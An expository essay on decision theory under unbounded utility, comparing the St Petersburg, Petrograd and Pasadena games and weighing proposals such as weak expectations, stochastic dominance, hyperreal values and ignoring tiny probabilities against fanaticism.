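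Sorting also helps with a pair of games devised by Martin Peterson. The Leningradskij game adds a free play of the St Petersburg gamble to the prize if heads first comes on toss 2, and the Leningrad game adds it if heads first comes on toss 3. The Leningradskij game is clearly better, since its bonus is twice as likely. Subtracting state by state leaves an infinite gain on toss 2 and an infinite loss on toss 3. Sorting first leaves finite losses and infinite gains, so the Leningradskij game ranks higher.

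In Paul Bartha's theory of relative utilities, from *Making Do Without Expectations*, the agent compares gambles with mixtures of other gambles. For example, a third game might pay two units more than the St Petersburg gamble on every toss. If the agent finds the Petrograd game exactly as good as an even chance of the third game or the St Petersburg gamble, the Petrograd game lies halfway between the two. But as Meacham points out, the theory requires the agent's preferences as an input. Someone who knows only the probabilities and the utilities can't use it to choose between gambles.

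### The average of many plays

Subtraction doesn't help with the Pasadena game, whose terms add up to different totals in different orders. Not playing pays zero, so subtracting it leaves the game's payoffs unchanged. Adding the terms in the order of the tosses gives about 0.69, but nothing so far has justified using that order.

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, looked for a justification in repeated play. For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff converges to the expected utility with probability 1 as the number of plays grows. The Pasadena game's average doesn't converge in this strong sense. A player who can decide after each play whether to continue can almost certainly make any profit they like, whatever the price per play. But if the player fixes a large enough number of plays in advance, the average is almost certain to be close to 0.69. Easwaran calls this value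 the game's weak expectation and proposes it as the fair price of a single play. It doesn't depend on the order in which the payoffs are listed.

The number of plays has to be extremely large, though. In a million plays, there is about a 6% chance that some single payoff exceeds a million units and so shifts the average by more than 1. In a trillion plays, the chance that a single payoff shifts the average by that much is still about 3%.

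In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) used a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. This objection seems serious because someone who plays once receives a single payoff, not the average over many plays.

Weak expectations are also of little help in comparing the original pair. The average payoff of the St Petersburg gamble keeps growing, to roughly 10 units after a thousand plays and 20 after a million, so neither game has a finite weak expectation. If the two games use the same tosses, the Petrograd game's average is always exactly one unit higher. If they use separate tosses, no number of plays makes the Petrograd game almost certain to finish ahead, because a single huge prize in either game can decide the result.

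Some gambles with payoffs of both signs have no weak expectation. Bartha's Arroyo game has an outcome for every positive whole number n, with probability 1/(n(n + 1)). The player wins n + 1 units if n is odd and loses n + 1 if n is even. Multiplying each payoff by its probability again gives the terms 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 and so on. But in N plays there is about a 63% chance of at least one win or loss larger than N, however large N is, so the average payoff never settles.

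In later work, Easwaran proposed leaving out every outcome whose utility is above N or below −N, calculating the expected utility of the rest, and letting N grow. The limit, called a principal value, is 0.69 for both the Pasadena and Arroyo games. This method uses the same cutoff for gains and losses. If the cutoff for losses were twice as large, the Arroyo game's value would fall to 0.35, while the Pasadena game's would stay the same. Meacham uses principal values in the full version of his theory, but reports that Easwaran is agnostic about them for lack of a principled argument in their favour.

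### Stochastic dominance as the whole rule

Tarsney (2018), in *Exceeding Expectations*, proposes comparing options without sums. Under this proposal, an option is permissible exactly when no other option stochastically dominates it. One option stochastically dominates another if it offers at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Nearly everyone accepts that choosing a dominated option is irrational, but Tarsney also makes the unusual claim that no other choice is irrational.

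This rule ranks the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg gamble. The Petrograd game is certain to pay at least 3, while the St Petersburg gamble has only an even chance of doing so. For every other amount, the Petrograd game is at least as likely to pay that much or more. The ranking holds whether or not the same coin tosses decide both games. The rule also permits refusing the St Petersburg gamble in favour of 100 units for certain, because the gamble has only a 1/64 chance of paying at least that much.

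The difficulty is that the rule also permits many other choices. Tarsney notes that the rule alone doesn't require you to choose a 50% chance of saving 1,000 lives over a 51% chance of saving ten. It also doesn't rank the Petrogradskij game above the St Petersburg gamble, because the St Petersburg gamble is twice as likely to pay at least 2¹⁰⁰. In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) calls it absurd to say that neither of two options is rationally better whenever neither dominates. Sempere would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail.

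Tarsney answers that such options rarely occur in isolation. An agent who cares about the total value in the world is also unsure how much value exists beyond its influence. Adding this uncertain background value to both options can make one dominate the other when it didn't before.

A worked case shows how. Suppose the background amount follows a Laplace distribution, whose probabilities fall exponentially on both sides of the centre, at a rate set by a scale ρ. You can save v lives for certain or take a chance p of saving a larger number, w. Comparing the probabilities at every level shows that the gamble dominates exactly when

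p × (1 − e^(−w/ρ)) ≥ 1 − e^(−v/ρ).

If ρ is much larger than v and w, this condition is almost the same as pw > v, so the agent has to save the larger expected number of lives. But the left side can never exceed p, however large w is. If ρ is a billion lives, no gamble with a chance of success below about one in a billion can dominate saving one life.

This is the same inequality as for an agent that maximises the bounded utility function 1 − exp(−x/c), with ρ in place of c. Below the threshold, the agent with bounded utility must refuse the gamble, whereas Tarsney's agent may accept or refuse. Tarsney's threshold depends on how unsure the agent is about the rest of the universe, so evidence about distant galaxies could change whether a risky rescue on Earth is compulsory or optional. This evidence matters because the rule depends only on the agent's chances of reaching each total, and the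 background uncertainty changes those chances.

Dominance has an odd consequence of its own. Suppose you hold a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble, and before the coin is tossed someone offers you double or nothing on the prize, to be decided by a second fair coin. Whatever the prize turns out to be, the offer is fair. But accepting it gives you a half chance of nothing, a quarter chance of 4, an eighth chance of 8 and so on. That is the original gamble with its lowest prize reduced from 2 to 0, so dominance forbids you to accept. Meacham's sorted comparison gives the same answer and puts the loss at 1 unit. He concludes that the principle that fair double-or-nothing bets are always permissible holds only in finite cases. (In combination with state-by-state comparison, dominance even forces preferences between gambles that give the same prizes the same probabilities, a conflict that belongs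 with the others among principles of choice.)

| Comparison | Difference state by state | Difference after sorting | Dominant option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, same tosses | 1 | 1 | Petrograd |
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, separate tosses | undefined | 1 | Petrograd |
| Petrogradskij and St Petersburg, same tosses | just under 1 | just under 1 | neither |
| St Petersburg and 100 units for certain | infinite | infinite | neither |
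| St Petersburg and double or nothing on its prize | undefined | 1 | St Petersburg |
| Pasadena and not playing | undefined | undefined | neither |

In *Decision theory unbound*, Goodsell (2024) starts from the most fundamental principles relating probability and value instead of a formula. He assesses these principles and aims to show that unbounded utility in ethics is compatible with a desirable decision theory. He then treats expected utility theory and principles about the symmetry of utility as further questions within that framework.

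### Infinite numbers of different sizes

Ord keeps the idea that each gamble has a value, but uses the hyperreal numbers, which include many infinities. A hyperreal number is an infinite sequence of ordinary numbers treated as one number. The number 5 is the sequence (5, 5, 5, ...). The infinite number ω is (1, 2, 3, ...), which is larger than 5 because every entry after the fifth is larger than 5. Arithmetic works entry by entry, so 2ω is (2, 4, 6, ...) and 1/ω is (1, 1/2, 1/3, ...), which is above zero but smaller than every positive ordinary number.

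Ord adds up an infinite series by using its running totals, in order, to define a hyperreal number. This amounts to stopping the sum at the term numbered ω. The running totals of 1 + 1 + 1 + … are 1, 2, 3, and so on, so this series equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

For the St Petersburg gamble, Ord goes through the utility levels 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, multiplying each level by its probability. Levels 2, 4, 8 and 16 contribute 1 each, and the levels between them contribute nothing. The running totals are 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, and so on. The nth total is log₂ n rounded down, so the gamble is worth

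⌊log₂ ω⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. This is infinite but far smaller than ω. A half chance of the gamble halves every probability and therefore every running total, so it is worth exactly half as much. For the same reason, tossing a coin to decide whether to make Pascal's wager is worth only half as much as making it, if salvation is worth some multiple of ω.

This undermines one argument for bounded utility. Some theorists bound utility because they think infinite expectations can't otherwise be compared, even though doing so changes the values of finite gambles. If infinite expectations can be compared directly, there is less reason to accept that change. The argument from Savage's axioms still stands, because Ord's theory gives up some principles of the same kind. It violates continuity, since any ordinary positive chance of a good worth ω is better than the St Petersburg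 gamble. It also allows a gamble to be worth more than any of its possible prizes. Someone who trades a guaranteed good worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋ for the St Petersburg gamble is certain to get a finite prize and regret the trade. Ord's best guess is that the principle against such trades fails in infinite cases, because the gamble is worth more than any finite amount.

Ord discusses several limits of the technique, and three of them matter for the Petrograd game.

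The first is that the method requires an arbitrary choice. For some pairs of sequences, the larger one keeps changing from position to position, so someone has to decide which positions count. An ultrafilter does this by selecting, for every set of positions, either that set or its complement, in a consistent way. Many ultrafilters exist, but nobody can fully specify one. The series 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … equals ω/2 + 1/2 if the odd positions count and −ω/2 if the even ones do. Ord prefers to accept only claims that are true for every ultrafilter. Whether this series is above zero is then indeterminate, but adding 7 to one of its terms definitely raises its value by 7.

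The same problem arises with the Petrograd game. Up to utility level 8, the St Petersburg gamble has contributed 3 and the Petrograd game only 2.75, because its prize of 9 comes one level later. At level 9 the Petrograd total rises to 3.875. The Petrograd game is slightly behind at every power of 2 and, from level 3 onwards, ahead everywhere else. If the ultrafilter contains the set of powers of 2, the better game gets the lower value.

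The second limit is that a gamble's value depends on the order of summing. Adding the St Petersburg gamble's terms toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω, while summing by utility level gives ⌊log₂ ω⌋. So the order determines whether the gamble is worth as much as a good of value ω or infinitely less. Ord suggests summing over probability, from the worst outcomes to the best, and stopping 1/ω short of the end. Like Meacham's sorting, this compares the St Petersburg and Petrograd games percentile by percentile, and it makes the Petrograd game better by 1 − 1/ω whatever the ultrafilter. Under this method, doubling the St Petersburg prizes also exactly doubles the gamble's value, whereas summing by utility level gives 2⌊log₂ ω⌋ − 2.

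The third is the cut-off. Ord has no principled reason for stopping at ω, and a sum that stopped at ω/2 would also include every finite term. Under the original method, the earlier cut-off would lower the St Petersburg gamble's value by 1, as much as the Petrograd game's extra unit adds. Comparisons are reliable only if both gambles use the same cut-off.

For streams of utility over time, Ord shows that the claims that are true for every ultrafilter give the same ranking as an older rule, the overtaking criterion. This criterion puts one stream above another if its running total eventually moves ahead and stays ahead. Using hyperreals also gives each option a value that people can use in further calculations. Ord acknowledges that his theory is fanatical, because a tiny but not infinitesimal chance of an infinitely good outcome beats every finite good. He guesses that the remedy is to limit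 how much morality can demand, so that choosing a worse option is sometimes permissible.

### Whether far-fetched outcomes cancel

Wild possibilities can make a difference even when they are equally likely whatever people do, though people often hope otherwise. In an example from Hájek and Smithson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, someone chooses between pizza and Chinese food. If each meal has even a minuscule chance of leading to the Pasadena game, neither has a defined expected utility, so expected utility theory can't recommend either.

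Relative expectations show when far-fetched possibilities cancel out of a comparison between two acts. Suppose pizza is worth 5 units to you and Chinese food is worth 3, and that someone will make you play the Pasadena game with a probability of 10⁻²⁰ whichever you order. If the coin tosses are the same in both cases, the game's payoffs cancel exactly, and pizza is better by 2. Sorting the outcomes before subtracting extends this result to meals that lead to separate games with separate coins. The sorted difference equals the difference in expected utility between the ordinary parts of the two acts, as long as the far-fetched part has the same probabilities for both acts and is independent of the ordinary part.

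Dominance gives a similar answer when some outcomes are infinite. Suppose either meal brings a 1% chance of an infinite good and a 1% chance of an infinite evil. Subtraction fails because infinity minus infinity is undefined, even within a single state. But both meals give the same chances of the infinite outcomes, and pizza gives a 99% chance of at least 5 units while Chinese food gives only a 1% chance, so pizza dominates.

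All this holds only if the act leaves the extreme probabilities exactly as they were. If ordering Chinese food makes a St Petersburg gamble more likely by one part in 10³⁰, the relative expectation of ordering it is infinite, and your preference for pizza no longer counts. If it also makes a matching gamble of losses more likely, the difference is undefined, even after sorting. Principal values and hyperreals can still rank the options by comparing the two increases in probability, but the ranking ignores which food you prefer, and only Tarsney's rule leaves you free to order the pizza.

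Even when every outcome is finite, two acts with almost equal probabilities for each outcome can differ greatly in expected utility. If an outcome worth 10⁵⁰ units has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ under one act and is less likely under the other by one part in 10¹⁵, that outcome still contributes a difference of 100,000 units.

Exact equality is most plausible where the evidence about two acts is symmetrical. Helping someone across a road may cause a hurricane decades later, but not helping may cause one too, and nobody has reason to think either more likely. The evidence about the mugger's offer is asymmetrical, because his promise is at least some reason to think that paying him will produce the reward. The cancellation fails for de Blanc's agent, because under some of its hypotheses one act has an enormous outcome and the rest have an ordinary one.

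### Error bounds on a difference

Relative expectations can have error bounds even when neither act has a finite expected utility. Suppose two acts never differ by more than D units in any state, and the agent has examined states with a total probability of m. The unexamined states can change the relative expectation by at most D × (1 − m) in either direction. A limit on utility bounds the error in an expected utility in the same way. For the original pair with shared tosses, D is 1, so after ten tosses the partial sum is 1,023/1,024 and the error is at most 1/1,024.

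The bound also works for a practical choice, even when the total value of the world is unlimited, if the agent can put a limit on how much its act could change that total. If a village well could never change the total by more than a million units, unexamined states with a combined probability of 10⁻⁸ could shift the answer by at most 0.01.

The other rules give weaker guarantees. Easwaran's weak expectation comes with a probable error for the average of many plays, but not for a single play. Some games have a range instead of a value. Meacham describes a variant of the Pasadena game whose partial totals move back and forth between 1 and 2 forever. Calculating more terms never narrows this range, but he still ranks the game above not playing because the totals stay above zero.

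Stochastic dominance gives only a ranking, and small errors in the probabilities can make dominance impossible to verify. If an agent knows each probability only to within one in a trillion, it can't check directly which of two St Petersburg-like games is more likely to reach the prizes beyond about the fortieth toss. It needs a general argument that covers every level, such as a proof that one game always pays one unit more.

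Finite calculation can't approximate Ord's values either. The millionth running total of the St Petersburg gamble is 19 and the billionth is 29, and both are infinitely far from ⌊log₂ ω⌋. The difference in value between two gambles can still be finite and have an error bound, but only if the agent can bound how much their payoffs differ in the states it hasn't examined. An agent that gives some probability to every computable hypothesis can't do this unless it is entitled to ignore the least probable ones.

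## The case for ignoring tiny probabilities and the case for fanaticism

In a 1714 letter, Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Someone who does this can ignore the rarest prizes in the St Petersburg gamble, the promises of Pascal's mugger and most of the far-fetched hypotheses that make expected utilities diverge. Fanaticism is the opposite view, that a large enough prize makes up for any reduction in its probability. Philosophers have derived fanaticism from principles that are hard to reject, although it sounds much less reasonable than ignoring tiny probabilities.

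### Where to draw the line

Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022) describes several proposed thresholds below which probabilities can be ignored. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, because reasonable people ignore that chance. His contemporary Condorcet preferred 1 in 144,768, the amount by which a 47-year-old man's chance of dying within a day exceeded a 37-year-old's. He thought nobody would worry about the difference. Bradley Monton, who defended Bernoulli's view in 2019 and named it "Nicolausian discounting", suggested 1 in 2 quadrillion, but he thinks people can, within reason, set their own thresholds.

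In the simplest version, the agent assumes that no outcome with a probability below the threshold will happen, then maximises expected utility as usual. With Buffon's threshold, only the first 13 prizes of the St Petersburg gamble count, because the thirteenth has a probability of 1/8,192 and the fourteenth 1/16,384. Each contributes 1 unit, so the gamble is worth 13. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to 1 adds less than 0.002. The same method gives the Pasadena game a value that doesn't depend on the order of the terms, because only finitely many terms remain.

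| Threshold | Value of the St Petersburg gamble | Value of the Pasadena game |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | 13 | 0.73 |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | 17 | 0.72 |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | 50 | 0.68 |

The Pasadena game led the philosopher Nicholas Smith to this view, in *Is Evaluative Compositionality a Requirement of Rationality?* (2014). Smith calls small enough probabilities "rationally negligible", meaning that a rational person may ignore them but doesn't have to. Monton holds that people should ignore them. If Smith is right, Pascal can rationally hand over his wallet or keep it.

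A threshold also makes expected utility finite for an agent that considers every computable hypothesis. If the agent treats each program as a separate hypothesis and weights it by the universal prior, only programs of up to 50 bits have probabilities above Monton's threshold. There are finitely many of these programs, and each one that finishes returns a finite utility. But the agent still can't put an error bound on its estimate, because any program that hasn't finished yet may return an enormous utility.

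### Outcomes, states and tails

Whether an outcome falls below the threshold can depend on how finely someone describes it. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) gives an example in which the devil offers you an even chance of ten years of happy life. The chance is far above any threshold if "ten happy years" is one outcome. But those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold, and an agent that counts them separately will assign the offer no value. *Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) raises the same objection under the name "partition sensitivity".

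To fix this, Kosonen suggests counting outcomes as the same if they have the same utility. This helps when the outcomes differ only in ways that don't matter to the agent, but not when the agent will live for between 0 and 1 years, with every length of life equally likely. Each length then has its own utility and a probability of zero, so the agent would have to ignore all of them.

Some versions ignore improbable states of the world instead of improbable outcomes, which can make a large practical difference. Suppose a catastrophe has a 10% chance of happening, and a donation would reduce that probability by one in a trillion. The probability of catastrophe is well above the threshold with or without the donation, so an agent that ignores only improbable outcomes gives the donation its full expected value. An agent that ignores improbable states gives it no value, because it ignores the one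 state in which the donation makes a difference. This second approach also needs a way to group states, since they can be divided finely enough to all fall below the threshold.

Beckstead and Thomas propose a version they call tail discounting, which avoids the problem of description. The agent sorts the outcomes from worst to best, leaves out both ends up to the threshold probability, and calculates the expected utility of the rest. With Buffon's threshold, the St Petersburg gamble is worth about 13.4. Dividing an outcome into many similar ones changes almost nothing, because the new outcomes stay next to each other in the order.

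The agent uses the omitted tails only to break ties. Without a tiebreaker, it would be indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a tiny chance of a prize, although the ticket can only make it better off. Kosonen notes that even with ignored outcomes as tiebreakers, the simplest version still violates dominance in more complicated cases. Tail discounting avoids these violations, but Beckstead and Thomas don't endorse it.

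### Small risks that add up

Someone who ignores a daily 1 in 10,000 chance of dying for 20 years has ignored a combined chance of about 52%. A person could avoid this mistake by considering the whole period at once. It is harder to avoid when many people are involved.

In one of Kosonen's examples, someone fires into the air at a celebration, and everyone nearby enjoys a few seconds of excitement. Suppose 200,000 people are nearby and each has a 1 in 250,000 chance of being hit. With Condorcet's threshold, each of them can ignore the danger and welcome the shot, but the bullet has an 80% chance of hitting somebody. An agent that ignores small probabilities must therefore either approve of the shot or give up the principle that an act is better if it is better for each person.

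In another example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth, and a million defence systems each have an independent 1 in 200,000 chance of stopping it at a small cost. Using all of them is more than 99% likely to save the planet, but every operator who ignores chances that small will do nothing. If the operators instead considered what they could achieve together, each one's decision would depend on how many others face the same choice, even if the others are too far away to influence. Defenders of a threshold would have to accept that dependence, and the same kind of dependence is one of the main objections to bounded utility.

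### Trouble near the threshold

No threshold for ignoring small probabilities excludes all the objectionable gambles and nothing else. Beckstead and Thomas point out that with a threshold of 0.00001, an agent with unbounded utilities will still give up any sure finite good for a 0.000011 chance of a large enough one. That hardly seems more sensible than doing so for a 0.00001 chance. A vague threshold may be more plausible, since it is also vague which gambles are objectionable, but it gives less guidance about probabilities near the threshold.

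Small differences in probability matter enormously close to the threshold. Suppose a hypothesis with a utility of 10¹² has a probability within 10% of Buffon's threshold, and the agent can't tell which side it is on. The hypothesis contributes either nothing or about 100 million to the expected utility. Tail discounting has a similar flaw. The agent won't prefer a chance just below the threshold of creating 10⁸⁰ lives to a chance just above it of creating one life, even if the two chances differ by only a few trillionths of a percent.

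Combining gambles can push their probabilities below the threshold, and Kosonen shows that this exposes the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that leaves it worse off for certain. With Buffon's threshold, an agent prefers a 1 in 5,000 chance of saving a million people to saving one person for certain. Now suppose it holds that gamble but gets to play only if a ten-sided die shows 1. The chance of saving the million falls to 1 in 50,000, which the agent ignores, so it will pay to switch to the single rescue. If the die does show 1, the chance is 1 in 5,000 again, and the agent will pay to switch back, so it has paid twice to end up with the gamble it started with. If the die shows any other number, the agent has paid once and neither option is played. An agent that foresees these trades might commit in advance to refusing them, but Kosonen regards such money pumps as perhaps the hardest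 problem for every version of the view that tiny probabilities should be ignored.

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for ignoring small probabilities either leads to choices much like a fanatic's or produces preferences that form a cycle.

Another proposal does without a probability threshold. The agent sets aside whatever it knows won't happen and maximises expected utility over the rest. You may well know that the mugger won't give you a thousand quadrillion happy days, in which case the size of the promise is irrelevant. But this proposal needs an account of when an improbable claim becomes one that you know to be false.

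### The devil's trades

Beckstead and Thomas argue for their central paradox with a story. You are about to die, and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. You accept, and he then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999.

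Each trade looks like a bargain. After ten of them you have a 99% chance of ten billion years. But after 50,000 trades, your chance of surviving the night is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.9 × 10⁻²²,

or about 2 in 10²². The ticket promises 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and you will almost certainly die that night, although you began with a guaranteed year.

The numbers in the story don't matter much. Even if each trade reduces your chance by much less than 0.1%, the devil can get it as close to zero as he likes in finitely many trades. So there are three possible responses. You can accept that the last ticket is better than the first, which is fanaticism (Beckstead and Thomas call it recklessness). You can hold that at some point a tiny reduction in your chance outweighs any increase in the prize, which they call timidity. Or you can deny that "better than" is transitive, and say that each ticket is better than the one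 before but the last is not better than the first.

Beckstead and Thomas say little about giving up transitivity and refer readers to the philosopher Larry Temkin's work on it. They aren't inclined to give it up themselves, but they think it would be fair to take the idea more seriously given the problems with the alternatives. The usual objection is that giving up transitivity exposes you to another money pump. If you prefer the first ticket to the last, you will pay the devil to reverse all 50,000 trades, and he can then offer you the same trades again.

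### Refusing a trade

An agent with a bounded utility function must refuse one of the trades. Suppose your utility for x more years of happy life is 1 − exp(−x/c), where c is ten billion years. The early trades multiply your utility by nearly ten and are well worth the risk. After 11 trades, you have a 98.9% chance of 100 billion years, which have a utility of 0.99995. Utility can't exceed 1, so the next trade would increase the utility of the prize by at most 0.005%. It would also reduce your chance of getting the prize by 0.1%, so you refuse it.

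A threshold also makes the agent refuse, but much later. The table assumes that without a bound, utility is proportional to the number of years.

| Utility and threshold | Trades accepted | Years on the final ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unbounded, no threshold | all 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 2 in 10²² |
| Unbounded, Monton's threshold | 35,214 | 10³⁵²¹⁴ | about 1 in 2 quadrillion |
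| Unbounded, Buffon's threshold | 9,205 | 10⁹²⁰⁵ | about 1 in 10,000 |
| Bounded, c = 10¹⁰ years | 11 | 10¹¹ | 98.9% |

A person who ignores small probabilities avoids fanaticism in the strict sense but still trades a guaranteed year of life for almost certain death. Bounding utility works much better in this case. Even if c is 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, the agent stops trading while it still has a 37% chance of survival.

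The disadvantage of a bound is that it makes an agent extremely cautious once a prize is close to the bound. With c at ten billion years, an agent that is certain to live for a trillion years would not accept a risk of 1 in 10⁴³ for any amount of extra life. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a fair coin. One option gives you 10¹⁰ happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails, and the other gives you 10⁸⁰ happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If 10¹⁰ years already takes you close enough to the bound, you should choose the first option to avoid the extra second. This happens with the exponential function if c is 100 million years and a second of misery is about as bad as a second of happiness is good. The extra years then add about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ to the utility of heads, while the extra second subtracts about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ from the utility of tails.

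Beckstead and Thomas show that a timid agent can refuse to give up even something small and unlikely, which may seem less sensible than protecting a good chance of an enormous prize. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of running, and if it runs it will save 1,000 lives. A timid agent might think that this is at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people. Suppose the machine is then redesigned to save 10,000 lives, with a 1% chance that it malfunctions when it runs and saves only 999, which looks like an obvious improvement. The next redesign saves 100,000 lives, or 998 if the machine malfunctions, and the changes continue in the same way. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ lives or, if it malfunctions, nobody. Its chance of saving anyone is then 9.9%, so the agent must think that at least one of the changes was no improvement, even though each offered a 9.9%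 chance of saving ten times as many people and only a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

Like Shulman's cheesecake agent, a timid agent may also base its choices on unlikely possibilities in which the world contains less good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians are nearly certain that the past was also wonderful. An agent with a bounded utility function may choose an action that helps a few people only if the records are fake over one that helps everyone alive if the records are accurate.

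### Accepting every trade

A defender of fanaticism can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years. In real life, anyone who made such an offer would probably be lying, and that suspicion is hard to set aside when thinking about the story. Beckstead and Thomas grant that fanatical choices might be reasonable if the probabilities really were as stated, but they object to what else a fanatic has to accept.

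A fanatic must prefer any chance of an infinite good, however small, to any finite good for certain. This is because a fanatic, by definition, prefers the same small chance of some large enough finite prize to the sure good, and the infinite good is better than that prize. Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could use their resources to build a utopia, but if they are fanatics, they will probably spend nearly everything on research into infinite value, even as they become steadily more certain that it will fail.

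Fanaticism might not change what people should do today. A flourishing civilisation is probably the best means of finding an infinite good, if there is one, and is worth having anyway. But fanaticism would change people's reasons. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and the awfulness of lung cancer would hardly matter in comparison.

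People sometimes defend expected utility maximisation by saying that it almost always works out best in the long run. Kosonen answers with a story in which Satan visits Pascal every 50 years. If Pascal accepts his offer, Satan tosses a biased coin. On tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain until the next visit. On heads, Satan creates a thousand googolplex happy planets. The chance of even one heads in 20 million visits is one in a googolplex. Maximising expected utility means accepting every time, which almost certainly leads to a billion years of pain and no happy planets. Refusing almost certainly works out better in the long run, so the long-run argument can't justify maximising expected utility in every case.

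In the 2025 essay *Expected Value Fanaticism*, Kosonen describes a money pump that works on fanatics. Suppose you are a fanatic with a ticket for the Petrograd game, which pays one unit more than the St Petersburg gamble. Once you learn your prize, you will pay $100 to exchange it for a play of the St Petersburg gamble, because you prefer that gamble to any finite prize. Foreseeing this, you will pay $50 beforehand to rule out the exchange. You have then paid to keep a ticket that you could have kept for nothing. The money pump depends on a gamble that is better than each of its possible prizes. Any fanatic, whether or not they maximise expected utility, is committed to such gambles unless they reject an even more basic form of dominance.

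### Lives in distant galaxies

The strongest objection to refusing a trade is that the agent's choices can then depend on people it will never affect. Suppose you can have either a 50% chance of creating a trillion good lives or a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating one. You should surely choose the 50% chance. Suppose also that one person will live in a distant galaxy in exactly the circumstances in which the 50% chance would succeed. Counting that person, you are choosing between a 50% chance of a trillion and one lives and a slightly higher chance of one life. For some such numbers, a timid agent will say that the slightly higher chance of one life is at least as good. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that timid agents care about distant galaxies in a way that makes little sense.

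Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, gives a stronger form of this argument that needs only two principles. One is stochastic dominance. The other, simple separability, is that you can ignore what happens in places you can't affect, at least when there are finitely many possibilities. To see how it works, compare creating one life for certain with a 10% chance of creating 11. Let a distant galaxy contain nobody if the 10% chance succeeds. Otherwise, let it contain between 1 and 10 people, each number having a 9% chance. The totals are then distributed like this:

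| Option | 1 life in total | Each total from 2 to 10 | 11 lives in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| A 10% chance of 11 lives | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The risky option stochastically dominates the safe one, because it differs only in moving a 1% chance from the lowest total to the highest. By simple separability, it is also better when you ignore the distant galaxy. The same construction works for a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000,001 lives, and for any other probability with a large enough prize, so fanaticism follows.

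Russell isn't persuaded, because unrestricted separability contradicts stochastic dominance. Let W be the St Petersburg gamble with prizes of 2 lives, 4 lives, 8 lives and so on. Let X and Y be gambles that each give one life fewer (1, 3, 7 and so on) with the same probabilities. W dominates both, so if each galaxy can be considered separately, having W in both galaxies is better than having X in one and Y in the other.

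Now suppose the same tosses settle W in both galaxies, and one extra coin is tossed. On heads, X creates 1 life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. On tails, they swap. Each still has a 1/2 chance of creating 1 life, a 1/4 chance of creating 3 and so on. But together they always create twice as many lives as W, so having X and Y can't be worse than having W twice.

A fanatic can keep simple separability, which doesn't lead to this contradiction. Russell asks why anyone should believe the restricted principle after giving up the general one, since the reason for both was that events you can't affect shouldn't matter. In her 2025 essay, Kosonen considers a different restricted principle, which applies only when events in the distant galaxy are probabilistically independent of your options. This principle is also consistent with dominance, and together they still imply fanaticism.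 It covers most realistic cases, since lives in other galaxies don't normally depend on our coin tosses. But its main attraction is that it avoids the contradiction, and that is a weak reason to think it's true.

### Digging in the Indus Valley

Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022) begins from Tarsney's result that uncertainty about background value can make one option dominate another. If the scale of that uncertainty is ten trillion lives, a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving 1.1 trillion people dominates saving one person for certain. Someone who rejects fanaticism might still think the gamble is no better than the certain rescue when there is no background uncertainty.

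Now suppose the uncertainty concerns the ancient Indus Valley, about which archaeologists know less than they do about ancient Egypt. (Real uncertainty about the valley doesn't extend to trillions of lives, but the argument needs only a possible case.) For now, you should choose the gamble, since it dominates. Further digging would tell you how many good lives there were. Once you knew, the number shouldn't affect your choice, which is the idea behind the Egyptology objection to bounded utility. So whatever the archaeologists found, you would conclude that the gamble is no better than the certain rescue. Wilkinson thinks it absurd to choose the gamble today if you already know you would conclude this, and he finds fanaticism easier to accept.

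Russell replies that the principle behind this reasoning rules fanaticism out. Under this principle, one option can't be better than another if there is some question for which it would be no better whatever the answer turned out to be. A fanatic who learns the prize from the Petrograd game will always think that prize is no better than an unplayed St Petersburg gamble. The principle therefore implies that the Petrograd game is no better than the St Petersburg gamble, but dominance implies that it is better. So Wilkinson's premises can't all be true.

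Again, a weaker principle avoids the contradiction. It says that if two options are equally good when some event doesn't happen, their overall ranking should be the same as their ranking when it does. Russell shows that this principle implies fanaticism about gains or about losses when combined with dominance, the irrelevance of known facts about the distant past, and some more technical assumptions. A fanatic about losses will accept any certain finite loss to avoid even a tiny chance of a sufficiently greater one.

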